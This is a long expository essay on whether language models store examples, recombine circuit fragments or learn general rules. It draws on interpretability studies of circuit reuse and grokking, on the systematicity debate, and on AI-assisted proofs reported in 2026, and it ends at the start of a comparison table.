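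Real training text favours separate parts more than this count suggests. It also gives each city's state and each state's flower, so a model needs the 50 + 10r entries anyway. A direct table would add another 50r entries, whereas a second copy of the state facts in higher layers would add only 10r. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) made a similar count for a small transformer. A memorising circuit had to store every derived fact, while a circuit that combined facts never needed more than two copies of the basic ones. The researchers used this difference to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), models can build the combining circuit without this delay if they see enough examples of both the facts and their combinations.

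Training doesn't always lead a model to combine facts, even when that takes less storage than memorising answers. When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relationships per person from 17 to four, some of their small models memorised the answer to each two-step question separately. These models hardly learned the one-step facts and failed on all held-out questions, although they had enough capacity to do much better by combining facts. The researchers suspect that the models filled up with memorised answers early on. To learn the basic facts, they would then have had to lose some of those answers first, and gradient descent does not easily make changes that temporarily worsen performance.

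Saving storage space can't be the only influence either. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes models that stored facts in an organised way even though a plain list of associations would have been just as compact and easier to find. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that models tended to skip the middle value when a simple geometric step led straight from the question to the answer.

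Someone who prefers the stored-examples view could object that the linked tables are only a compressed set of examples. This is fair for facts, since the model can't work out from first principles that Lubbock is in Texas, and the entry is what remains of the documents that mentioned it. But this compression changes what the model can do. If training adds a 51st city with a single entry that places it in a state, the linked tables immediately give r answers about the city that no example contained, while the direct table gives none. Someone who counts a store that works like this as "a compressed set of examples" already accepts most of what the recombination view claims.

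### Components that serve two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for components that GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, uses in more than one task. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at a school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and should give the pencil's colour. They replaced individual attention heads' activity with activity from a slightly different prompt and measured how much the answer changed. When they took the most important 2% of heads for each task, the two tasks shared 25 of 32, or 78%.

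The heads also did similar work in both tasks. Some detected a repeated word, and others, called mover heads, copied one of the candidate words to the output. In the task with names, inhibition heads between these two groups steered the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the task with colours, different heads pointed them towards the object in the question. Circuits do not always overlap like this, and Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for comparing numbers in a smaller version of GPT-2 shares almost no heads with the circuit for names.

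GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with a fourth head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. They had to know the right answer to do this, so the improvement is weak evidence on its own. Better evidence is that the mover heads, which come later in the network and were not altered, paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the circuit for names would predict. The connection between the two groups of heads evidently worked on the colour task, even though the model did not normally make good use of it there. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the signal about which object the question means forms in too late a layer for the inhibition heads to use it.

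As with whole MLP layers, two tasks may share an attention head without sharing a step. A task also may not have a single circuit, since *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from Merullo and colleagues' work and a later study that reuse can occur but should not be assumed in a new setting.

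### Merging circuits by hand, and letting training do it

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried combining circuits directly in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For each operation, they found a set of neuron activations that was largely sufficient to perform it when all other activations were held at their average values. They then merged pairs of these circuits. Neither the circuit for repeating a string nor the one for reversing it could copy a string and add its last symbol again, but the merged circuit did this correctly 78% of the time. Merging the circuits for reversing a string and for swapping its first and last symbols produced a circuit that correctly moved the first symbol to the end 33% of the time.

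Merging the reversing circuit with the swapping circuit reduced its accuracy at reversing from 96% to 45%. It is also not obvious why combining the circuits for repeating and reversing should produce echoing. The full network had already learned to echo with more than 95% accuracy, and merging two circuits switches more of that network back on. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the merger shifts the network's activity towards a region that matches one of the tasks it can already do. If so, the merger recovered an ability the network already had rather than creating a new one.

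In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) worked on a larger scale. They extracted 39 circuits from the speech model HuBERT, each detecting one English vowel or consonant. Switching on two circuits at once made the detectors much less accurate, because dense circuits dominated sparse ones and a connection that helped one detector could harm another. So the researchers merged the circuits one matrix at a time, and accepted a shared matrix only if no detector's score fell by more than 0.02. Another circuit determined whether the vowel or the consonant came first. The merged system transcribed syllables such as "ba" or "ab" with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 66.0% when all the circuits ran separately.

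So dozens of circuits can share components with little interference, at least after someone has resolved the conflicts. But in the argument about Lubbock, recombination means that one fragment uses the result of another. That does not happen here, because the vowel detectors do not use the consonant detectors' results. The system only puts the two results in order.

In both experiments the researchers did the merging, so the results can't show that a model combines circuits by itself. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) avoided this problem in *Assign and Add* by training a two-layer transformer in the ordinary way and only then examining what it had learned. The task was addition modulo 59, where the count returns to zero after 58. The numbers could be written directly or as letters with assigned values, as in "c = 1, c + 3". Exoo, Bietti and Sous left about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers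 out of training in every form, and kept some letters out of certain positions. The trained network was right on 99.4% of sums with held-out pairs and 99.6% of sums with letters in held-out positions.

The network's attention looked up the number that a letter stood for and passed it to the same MLP layer that added numbers given directly. The vectors reaching this layer were almost the same in both cases. When the researchers isolated the part that adds and gave it every pair of numbers, it was 99.94% accurate. The network learned addition in roughly the first 5,000 steps of training, then quickly learned the routing for letters. For one letter in an unfamiliar position, the routing began to work only after about 14,500 steps.

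Here training joined a new fragment to an older one without any help. The addition fragment also gave correct answers for sums that were absent from training, so it can't be a list of sums from training. This bears on the objection about compressed examples. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model, also uses its addition features in more than one kind of text.

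However, the network had already combined the two fragments in training, which included many sums with letters. Networks handled sums of two letters reliably only if they had seen about one of these for every five sums without letters. Only the particular numbers and positions were new in the test. The addition fragment also follows a general rule, so Exoo and colleagues have produced evidence for rule learning as well as recombination. Their network seems to have learned a rule and then reused it in combination with the other fragment.

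### Steering larger models one step at a time

Researchers have looked for reusable reasoning steps in larger models. In *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Microsoft's Phi-4. They sorted the model's internal activity during long solutions into 50 clusters, read the text where each cluster occurred, and labelled some of them with steps such as "compute distance". For a given step, they averaged the outputs of the most relevant attention heads to get a vector, and added it to the residual stream while the model looked for the shortest route through a set of cities.

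The vector for generating a path increased the number of routes the model tried by up to 144%. The vector for going to the nearest city next increased the proportion of routes built this way by up to 56%, but it also roughly doubled the number of times the model checked its work. All these figures are the largest effects across the layers and strengths that the researchers tried. Some vectors worked across subjects, with vectors taken from solutions to competition mathematics problems making the model try more routes.

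The test closest to the recombination argument added two vectors, one from a task of naming the last point on a path and the other from a task of choosing the point with the higher reward. With both vectors, Llama-3-8B could choose the path whose last point had the higher reward, about as well as when it had worked examples in the prompt. The effect was weaker in Phi-4. This combination was also made by hand, and Lippl and colleagues accept that the models may partly rely on similar examples from training. The result still suggests that some steps in real language models take a form that other steps can use.

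### More combinations than examples

Another argument relies on counting and doesn't require looking inside a model. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) point out that the number of combinations grows as a power of the number of skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10^14 groups of four. A training set of ten trillion tokens contains about 10^11 passages of 100 tokens. If every passage required five skills, each would cover five groups of four, and the whole set would cover at most about 0.1% of the groups. A model that could handle 10% of the groups must have learned to handle nearly all of that 10% without an example.

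Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect this competence. They treat each passage as requiring a random set of skills, and they measure competence on a skill by how often the model correctly answers questions about passages that require it. They then use the known relationship between a model's size and its prediction error, in which a tenfold increase in parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. With half the error rate, the larger model fails on pairs of passages about as often as the smaller one fails on single passages, if a mistake on either passage counts as a failure. The larger model should therefore be about as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills, and another tenfold increase should give the same competence at groups of four.

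The theory's weak point is its assumption that skills mix at random. In real text, the skills needed for organic chemistry and for rhyming rarely appear together. The theory also considers only models tested on the same kind of text they were trained on, so it doesn't cover combinations that people never write.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Skill-Mix*. They drew random sets of skills from a list and asked chatbots to write a text that used every skill in the set. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once, and they calculated that it was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

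The count rules out a separate stored example for every combination, but not a model that recalls a passage with three of the four skills and adds the fourth. Some combinations are also easier than they look, because a writer can use a metaphor in one sentence and irony in the next without connecting them. The argument is strongest for tasks that require applying one skill to the result of another.

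### What should happen if models recombine circuits

If this view is correct, training a model on one part of a task should help with every combination that uses that part. For example, training on more documents about the Texas state flower, none of which mentions a city, should improve the model's answers when it is asked for the flower of the state that contains Lubbock, Dallas or Houston. The stored-examples view predicts much less improvement.

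The success should be patchy, however, and Johnston and colleagues work out which two-step questions a model should get right in one forward pass. A table of separate answers fails on every held-out question. Two linked stores, one in lower layers and one in higher layers, succeed if other training questions have used the first fact as a first step and the second fact as a second step. A single store that the model could consult twice would succeed whenever it contained both facts. Ordinary transformers can't consult a store twice in one pass, so the recombination view predicts the pattern for two linked stores. Many of the failures should disappear when the model writes out the intermediate result, even if the whole problem resembles nothing in the training data.

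If a model uses one circuit for several answers, disabling that circuit should affect all of them. For example, researchers might use a question about Lubbock to find the step that links Texas to its state flower, the bluebonnet. If they disable that step, the model should also lose the answer for Dallas and Houston, but keep other facts about all three cities. If the model instead stored each city's answer separately, it would lose only the answer for Lubbock.

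Tracing the answer back to the training data should lead to two groups of documents, one about where Lubbock is and the other about the state flower of Texas. Few documents should resemble the whole question.

The view also implies that a model can't produce an answer that needs a step none of its fragments performs. For example, a model that added long numbers by chaining memorised sums of single digits, but had never been trained to carry, should handle new numbers easily but go wrong when a sum requires carrying.

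## The view that models learn general rules

Few people would say that a model knows how to add if it fails whenever a sum requires carrying, even if it handles many new numbers correctly. Someone who knows the rule can add any two whole numbers of any length. So recombination faces a challenge from the opposite side to the stored-examples view, because joining familiar parts in familiar ways does not amount to knowing a rule.

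### Minds without gaps

This challenge is much older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that neural networks can't explain why anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They call this property of human thought systematicity. All native speakers have it, but someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily lack it, because you can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest.

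Their explanation is that thoughts have parts. A mind that can think that John loves the girl has separate symbols for John, the girl and loving, and a structure that marks who loves whom. The same parts are enough to think that the girl loves John. In a neural network, as they understood it, the state for one sentence need not share any parts with the state for the other. A network could also learn to conclude that John went to the store from a sentence that names him among two or four people who went, but not among three.

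Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a network that behaved systematically, but objected that nothing in the theory of networks ensured it. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that one systematic network would not contradict them, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

The philosopher David Hume thought that the imagination could take ideas apart and recombine the pieces, making a unicorn out of a horse and a horn. In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn say that Hume "cheated", because his theory officially allowed only association, which links ideas that occur together but can't rearrange their parts. They say that someone with structured ideas but only association has "the can but not the opener". Similarly, a language model with circuit fragments would still need a general way of joining them.

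### Training on thousands of invented languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, proposed such a training method. They made up small languages in which strings of nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles. In one, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Other words are functions. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Blicket" puts the colour on its left on both sides of the colour on its right, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what is on either side of it, so the whole string "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green.

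They trained an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 of these languages, each with its own words and rules. For each language, the network had to translate new strings after receiving 14 worked examples. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality because the network practises learning many languages instead of just one. After training, they fixed its parameters and gave it a language it had not seen.

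Twenty-five people took the same test and answered 80.7% of the questions correctly. The best network answered every question correctly when it gave its most probable response, and 82.4% correctly when its responses were sampled according to their probabilities. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people. In a separate test, a network is shown the command "jump" once and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". The method reduced the error rate on this test from 99.27% to 0.22%.

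The method failed completely on two other kinds of test, one with longer outputs than in training and one with new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new language resembles the training languages, even if the strings are new. They still presented their results as an answer to the 1988 challenge.

### Familiar patterns with new words in them

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found gaps in what the network released by Lake and Baroni could learn. The rules in its training always produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word meaning "repeat three times", but not "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it did not reliably learn "repeat four times" either, although its training included rules of lengths three and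 five. The original network's accuracy also depended on the colour a word stood for. On one type of string, it was right 62% of the time when the unfamiliar word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

They also argue that better scores would not have settled the matter. Suppose a language had only four possible sentences. A mind could store all four as a list and never make a mistake, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has exactly those four. This is a fair reading of the 1988 argument, which was about explaining human minds. The gaps matter more to someone who wants to predict what an AI model will do on new inputs.

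Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test so far, in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a network has learned rules. The weakest is accuracy on benchmark questions drawn in the same way as the training questions. Behavioural evidence is stronger, and requires the network to keep applying a rule when researchers deliberately change a problem's structure. For grammar-level evidence, researchers would have to recover the rules themselves from the network's internal computations.

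Their own copy of the transformer reached 95.2% on the benchmark, which consists of 2,000 new questions about 200 languages. But if we ignore which nonsense word carries which rule, 178 of the languages used a set of three rule forms that had also occurred together in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new set, and only one contained a form absent from training. Most questions were also easy. Accuracy was 74.0% on those whose main rule joined two strings of any length.

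The behavioural tests changed one thing at a time. As the questions lengthened from two words to eight, all within the training range, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. With nine words, one more than in any training question, it was 16.3%. Lake and Baroni had already conceded that their method doesn't extend to greater lengths, so the fall within the training range is the more serious problem. A general rule for swapping the two sides of a string would not depend on how the words were divided between them, but on seven-word strings the transformer was right 74% to 78% of the time if one side was a single word and only 36% to 51% if both were longer.

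The transformer scored 0% on rules that use their input only once, such as "repeat once". To test whether it would fail on any unfamiliar rule, Willkomm and colleagues also paired familiar inputs with familiar output patterns that had never gone together in training. It scored 95% on these, almost the same as on pairings it had practised. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 45% when they instead changed a property that all the training rules shared, for example by putting the function word first or giving it three inputs. The transformer had just as many examples of these rules to learn from, though for some of them it couldn't reliably reproduce even the examples.

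The most revealing test used two familiar rules in a chain. One function word, f, swaps its two sides, and another, g, leaves them in order. An example is the string "red f green g blue f yellow". Here colour names replace the nonsense words, and f is listed before g in the language's rules. The first part, "red f green g blue", gives green, blue, red. Swapping this with yellow gives yellow, green, blue, red. For strings of this kind, the transformer produced the correct outputs for both parts 98.8% of the time when they were given separately, but it never produced the correct output for the whole string. Its output was usually the one that would be correct if all three function words were f, which in this example is yellow, blue, green, red.

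Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network's success "reflects recombination, not rule abstraction". By recombination they mean putting new words into patterns the network has practised, which is a weaker ability than combining circuit fragments from different examples. The chain also fits awkwardly with the recombined-circuits view, because the network could evidently do each step but failed to do one after the other. It had no chance to write out the result of the first step, though doing so often helps language models.

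They did not examine the networks' internal mechanisms, so their conclusion is only about behaviour. They also did not test large language models, or people on the harder questions. They suggest that larger models may have the same weakness, hidden by the variety of their training data, but the studies they cite for this tested much weaker models than today's.

Their tests also cover only rules that a network must pick up from examples in its input. The results may differ for rules that a network learns in its parameters during training. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that small transformers generalised by similarity to examples when the information was in the prompt, but by rule when they had learned it in training. Large models trained on language generalised more by rule even when the information was in the prompt.

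### Addition on a circle

The best case for a learned rule comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and it also occurs when small transformers learn to combine facts.

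The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds. An ordinary clock shows the idea with smaller numbers: seven hours after eight o'clock, it is three o'clock. The network's method would go like this:

1. Look up the position of each number on a circle. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.
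2. Combine the two positions with the rules of trigonometry. The cosine of the total angle is cos x cos y − sin x sin y = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0. Its sine is sin x cos y + cos x sin y = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. These are the values for 90 degrees, the position of 3. The number 15 never appears.
3. Give every possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.
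4. Do the same with circles on which each hour is a different angle, and add up the scores. If an hour is 150 degrees, 3 scores 1 again but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Over the two circles, 3 has a total of 2, and no other number has more than 1.

With 113 numbers and a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network used five circles, or frequencies.

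To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed individual frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five made its answers much worse, while removing all the others made them slightly better. A formula with only the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores across all pairs and all possible answers. A list of memorised sums would be very unlikely to fit such a formula.

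They detected the switch from memorising by testing copies of the network saved earlier in training. For each copy, they measured the error with only the five frequencies kept, and the error on the training pairs with those five removed. If the network has memorised the pairs, removing five frequencies should raise the error only a little, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies.

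For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage, although the network's performance with them intact hardly changed. The network was already building the circular method while its answers to new pairs were still poor. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers disappeared. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters during training. The circular method needs smaller parameters than the memorised list, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never switched to the circular method.

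The accuracy score was thus misleading about when the network learned the rule. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that leftover memorised answers interfere with the general method until training removes them. But these measurements depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers found only in the finished network, so they could not have used the measurements to predict when the switch would happen.

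*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the delay and the trigonometry in an image model that adds numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings can lead a network to learn a different circuit for the same task. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses another method to add two-digit numbers.

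In Willkomm and colleagues' terms, this is close to grammar-level evidence, because the researchers recovered the procedure itself. The finding is still narrow. The network can take only 113 numbers as input, and it trained on nearly a third of all possible sums of those numbers. It generalises to new pairs of familiar numbers but cannot represent larger numbers.

### Recalling features and combining them

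Even this exact method starts by looking something up, since the network has to store the position of every number. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that deep networks in general both compute and look things up. They are usually described as combining simple features into complex ones, as when an image model detects a circle from its edges. That description fits poorly when a chatbot writes a biography of the basketball player Michael Jordan, because the prompt doesn't contain the facts. Instead, a "Michael Jordan" feature activates others, such as "plays basketball", through associations stored in the parameters. Beckmann calls this feature recall, which is different from retrieving a training example.

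The difficulty is that both descriptions fit the same arithmetic. A layer's basic operation is

y_k = Σ_i x_i w_ik,

where x_i is the activity of input feature i, y_k is that of output feature k, and w_ik is the weight between them. If we look at one output, its weights describe the combination of inputs it responds to. If we look at one input, its weights list the outputs it brings up. Beckmann accepts that the distinction may only be a useful way of looking at networks, but proposes a measure that could make it more than that. For each output, divide the largest weight by the sum of all of them, ignoring signs. A result near 1 means that one input does most of the work, which suggests recall. A low result suggests combination. If the results for a real model fell into two clear groups, this would be evidence of a real boundary. Beckmann has not yet tried this.

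The measure seems to need changing, because it would misclassify one step of the circular method. Looking up a number's cosine is clearly recall, since each input position holds only one number at a time. Yet the cosine feature has weights from all 113 numbers, and the ratio is about 0.014, which would count as combination. Beckmann mentions a possible variant that multiplies each weight by the activity of its input on a particular occasion. For the cosine lookup, this variant would give 1, which correctly counts as recall.

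### Where a rule begins

Recombination and a general rule differ in degree if we go by behaviour alone. A model may handle a few, most or all new combinations, and no particular percentage separates recombination from a rule.

A mechanism that follows a general rule differs in kind from one that doesn't, and the difference is in how its parts are joined. Suppose one model has a connection that carries from the units to the tens and a separate one that carries from the tens to the hundreds. Another model has a single step that moves one column to the left, takes any carry along and repeats the addition. Both can use the same memorised sums of single digits, and both may add three-digit numbers perfectly. Only the second has a rule for addition, because it joins columns in the same way whichever columns they are.

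A transformer can't repeat a step indefinitely in one forward pass, so even the second model would fail on long enough numbers unless it wrote out its working. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) trained language models to write out their working, reciting and following the rules of addition in the prompt one step at a time. After training on numbers of up to five digits, with as few as 100 examples, the models could add numbers of up to 12 digits. Since the prompt supplied the rules, this is evidence that models can follow a general procedure, but not that they would discover it.

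Failure on inputs longer than any in training is therefore weak evidence against a rule. Failure on a short chain of two familiar steps is much stronger evidence, because a general way of joining steps should work there. But a model may have a rule for one step without a general way of joining it to others. For example, the network that learned addition modulo 59 had a rule for adding, but reused it for letters only after training had built the routing.

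## What a new output proves, and what further evidence would separate the views

All three views allow for outputs that appear nowhere in the training data, so novelty alone can't show which view is right. It can rule out the simplest kind of copying, and researchers have measured how common such copying is.

### Counting new word sequences

In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) compared the output of several language models with their training data. The largest model, GPT-2, had trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages, and three smaller models had trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model continued 1,000 passages for about 1,000 words, and the researchers counted a sequence of words as new if it appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the same text. Because people repeat each other too, the researchers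 made the same count for the human-written continuation of each passage.

In the output of the Wikipedia models, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences and 17% to 22% of three-word sequences were new, compared with 6% and 31% in the human text. But most sequences of five or more words were new, and for sequences longer than six words, the models repeated the training data less than the human writers did. In the output of one Wikipedia model, 74% of sentences had an overall grammatical structure that no training sentence had.

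Every model occasionally copied 100 words or more from its training data, and GPT-2 several times reproduced a passage of over 1,000 words, although nobody was trying to extract one. McCoy and colleagues think this happens with text that occurs many times in training. For example, the Wikipedia data included 159 articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition, in different years. All three models trained on that data produced the same 100-word passage, which appeared 56 times in the data.

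So GPT-2 did not mostly recite. The counts are much weaker evidence against retrieval with small changes. Suppose a model copies a passage but replaces every tenth word. Every ten-word sequence then contains a replaced word and can count as new, as can half of the five-word sequences. The grammar result is harder to explain by word replacement, because replacing single words usually doesn't change a sentence's structure. But joining half of one stored sentence to half of another would often produce a new structure.

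The software that picks each token can also make a model's output more novel, without improving the model, by choosing improbable tokens more often. McCoy and colleagues tried many such settings, and every change that increased novelty also lowered the text's score on an automatic measure of quality. To compare settings, they scored each word by the length of the shortest new sequence ending with it, capping the score at five. GPT-2 averaged 4.41 at the setting closest to human writing, compared with 4.47 for the human text.

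A program that picked words at random would produce highly novel text, so new outputs are better evidence about a model when they must also be correct. Correctness is easiest to establish in mathematics.

### From no insights to famous theorems

In early 2025 Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of intelligent agents, claimed that language models had never produced a new insight. He thought they were incapable of a certain kind of thinking, and he doubted that many small advances would add up to a conceptual one. A RAND commentary, *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), also could not point to a new conceptual discovery by a language model. It noted that anyone can get a correct new result by joining a few well-known facts in a simple chain, and that the hard part is finding an interesting one.

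Wyeth's claim is no longer true. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts 13 famous open problems solved in 2026, all with AI. From 2015 to 2025, about three were solved each year, none with AI. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Four days later, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most frequent operations in computing. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that mathematicians had wanted to know for over fifty years how few steps this operation can take. OpenAI's answer is that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power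 9/4.

These results rule out recall of a finished answer, since nobody had published a proof for the models to recall. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another mathematician had worked on his own proof for over a decade but released it only after Alpöge's announcement. We can also rule out a lucky imitation of a proof, because Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

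Some of the results also contradicted what most mathematicians believed. Many expected the exponent of matrix multiplication to be 2. Pagel lists two other conjectures that mathematicians expected to be true and that AI helped disprove: the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would not have reached any of these three results. The Riemann hypothesis is different because almost everyone already believed it and only the proof was missing.

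### How a proof could still consist of familiar steps

A long proof takes a very large number of forward passes. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, writing 17 million lines takes about 170 million passes, not counting failed attempts. Pagel compares the process to a research team's work. The AI system proposes a strategy, breaks the problem into smaller claims and tries to prove each one. Many attempts run in parallel, some agents supervise others and abandon attempts that aren't working, and a human mathematician frames the question and guides the work. At any point, the model could be adapting a step from a stored proof, combining circuit fragments in a new way, or following a general rule.

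Search and checking can also let a model complete a long task reliably even when its individual suggestions are unreliable. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps, and a model that recalls steps from similar proofs suggests a suitable one only 5% of the time. Without checking, it would almost never finish. If a checker can recognise a suitable step, the model can keep trying, and the chance of failing 300 times in a row is about one in five million. With up to 300 tries per step, the model would complete the proof more than 99.9% of the time.

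Real proofs are harder than this, because Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can. Pagel responds to such comparisons by arguing that brute force can't solve these problems. She is right if brute force means blind search, since 100 valid options at each of 1,000 steps would give 10^2000 routes. So the model must strongly favour promising steps. That preference could come from memories of similar proofs, from fragments that respond to particular features of a problem, or from general rules about what makes a step useful, and we can't tell which from a finished proof.

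### What mathematicians have found in the proofs

The best-understood case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's system proved in October 2026. Number theorists have since worked through the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), it used hidden connections between old concepts and needed no new ones, though mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

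James Maynard of the University of Oxford reacted differently to an earlier result on prime numbers by an unreleased version of Claude. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different proofs, and because a mathematician may count a connection that nobody had noticed as a new idea.

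Mathematicians know little more than the outline of the announced proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides it into one hard estimate, about sums over prime numbers up to x, and two well-understood transformations that lead from the estimate to the hypothesis. The estimate uses established tools, including theta lifts, a standard construction that carries a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Unusually, the proof applies about √x theta lifts in a row. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, which settles the corresponding question for a different kind of number system. An essential ingredient of Stepanov's argument is hard to find among the whole numbers, so the proof replaces it with long chains of theta lifts, whose length Claude suggested.

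The proof's plan adapts a known one, as we would expect on the stored-examples view. But the replacement part was not in the original, and the change was large. The proof also draws on an unusually wide range of mathematics. Zador compared it with four other Lean proofs, three of them by humans, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He sorted the steps of all five into 35 fields. The Riemann proof covered 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields. The comparison is rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and assigned whole files to fields automatically, based on their names and the names of the results in them.

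Zador recounts that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far the proof looks more like a new connection, but this could change because nobody has read the whole proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities still expect mathematicians to explain its "new ideas", and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

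The matrix multiplication proof may contain a new result partway through. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model first proved that checking whether all the items in a list are different takes a number of operations that grows faster than the length of the list. Only weaker bounds were known for problems of this kind. If the result is new, the model could not have recalled it as a finished result either. But this step needed a long argument of its own, so we can still ask whether the model produced that smaller proof by recombining circuits or by drawing on memorised examples.

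There is less evidence of novelty in the strongest sense, a new kind of structure. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models a great deal, reports little sign of sustained theory-building from them in his own work. He wrote this shortly before the proofs of October and November. Wyeth's doubt about conceptual advances therefore remains harder to settle than his literal claim.

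Describing a proof as "a synthesis of well-known ideas" does not directly support the recombined-circuits explanation. A mathematician's "idea" can take a chapter to explain, and a model that uses one needs a great many forward passes and probably many circuits. The model might also write two ideas into its chain of thought and work out the connection there. It could take an old technique from a stored example and find a new connection by applying a general method of argument. Even a complete list of the known techniques in a proof would not rule out any of the three explanations.

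### Five tests on one small question

The views are easier to separate on a question that takes two steps. Suppose a model correctly answers "bluebonnet", in one forward pass, when someone asks for the state flower of the state that contains Lubbock. Researchers could then run five tests:

1. Train the model without any document that links Lubbock to the bluebonnet, but keep the documents that place Lubbock in Texas and those that name the Texas flower. Ask the question again.
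2. Find the internal step that leads from "Texas" and "state flower" to "bluebonnet", switch it off, and ask about several cities.
3. Replace the "Texas" feature with "California" partway through the forward pass.
4. Estimate how much each training document influenced the answer.
5. Remove selected documents from the training data and train the model again from the start.

| Test | Stored examples | Recombined circuits | General rule |
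|---|---|---|---|
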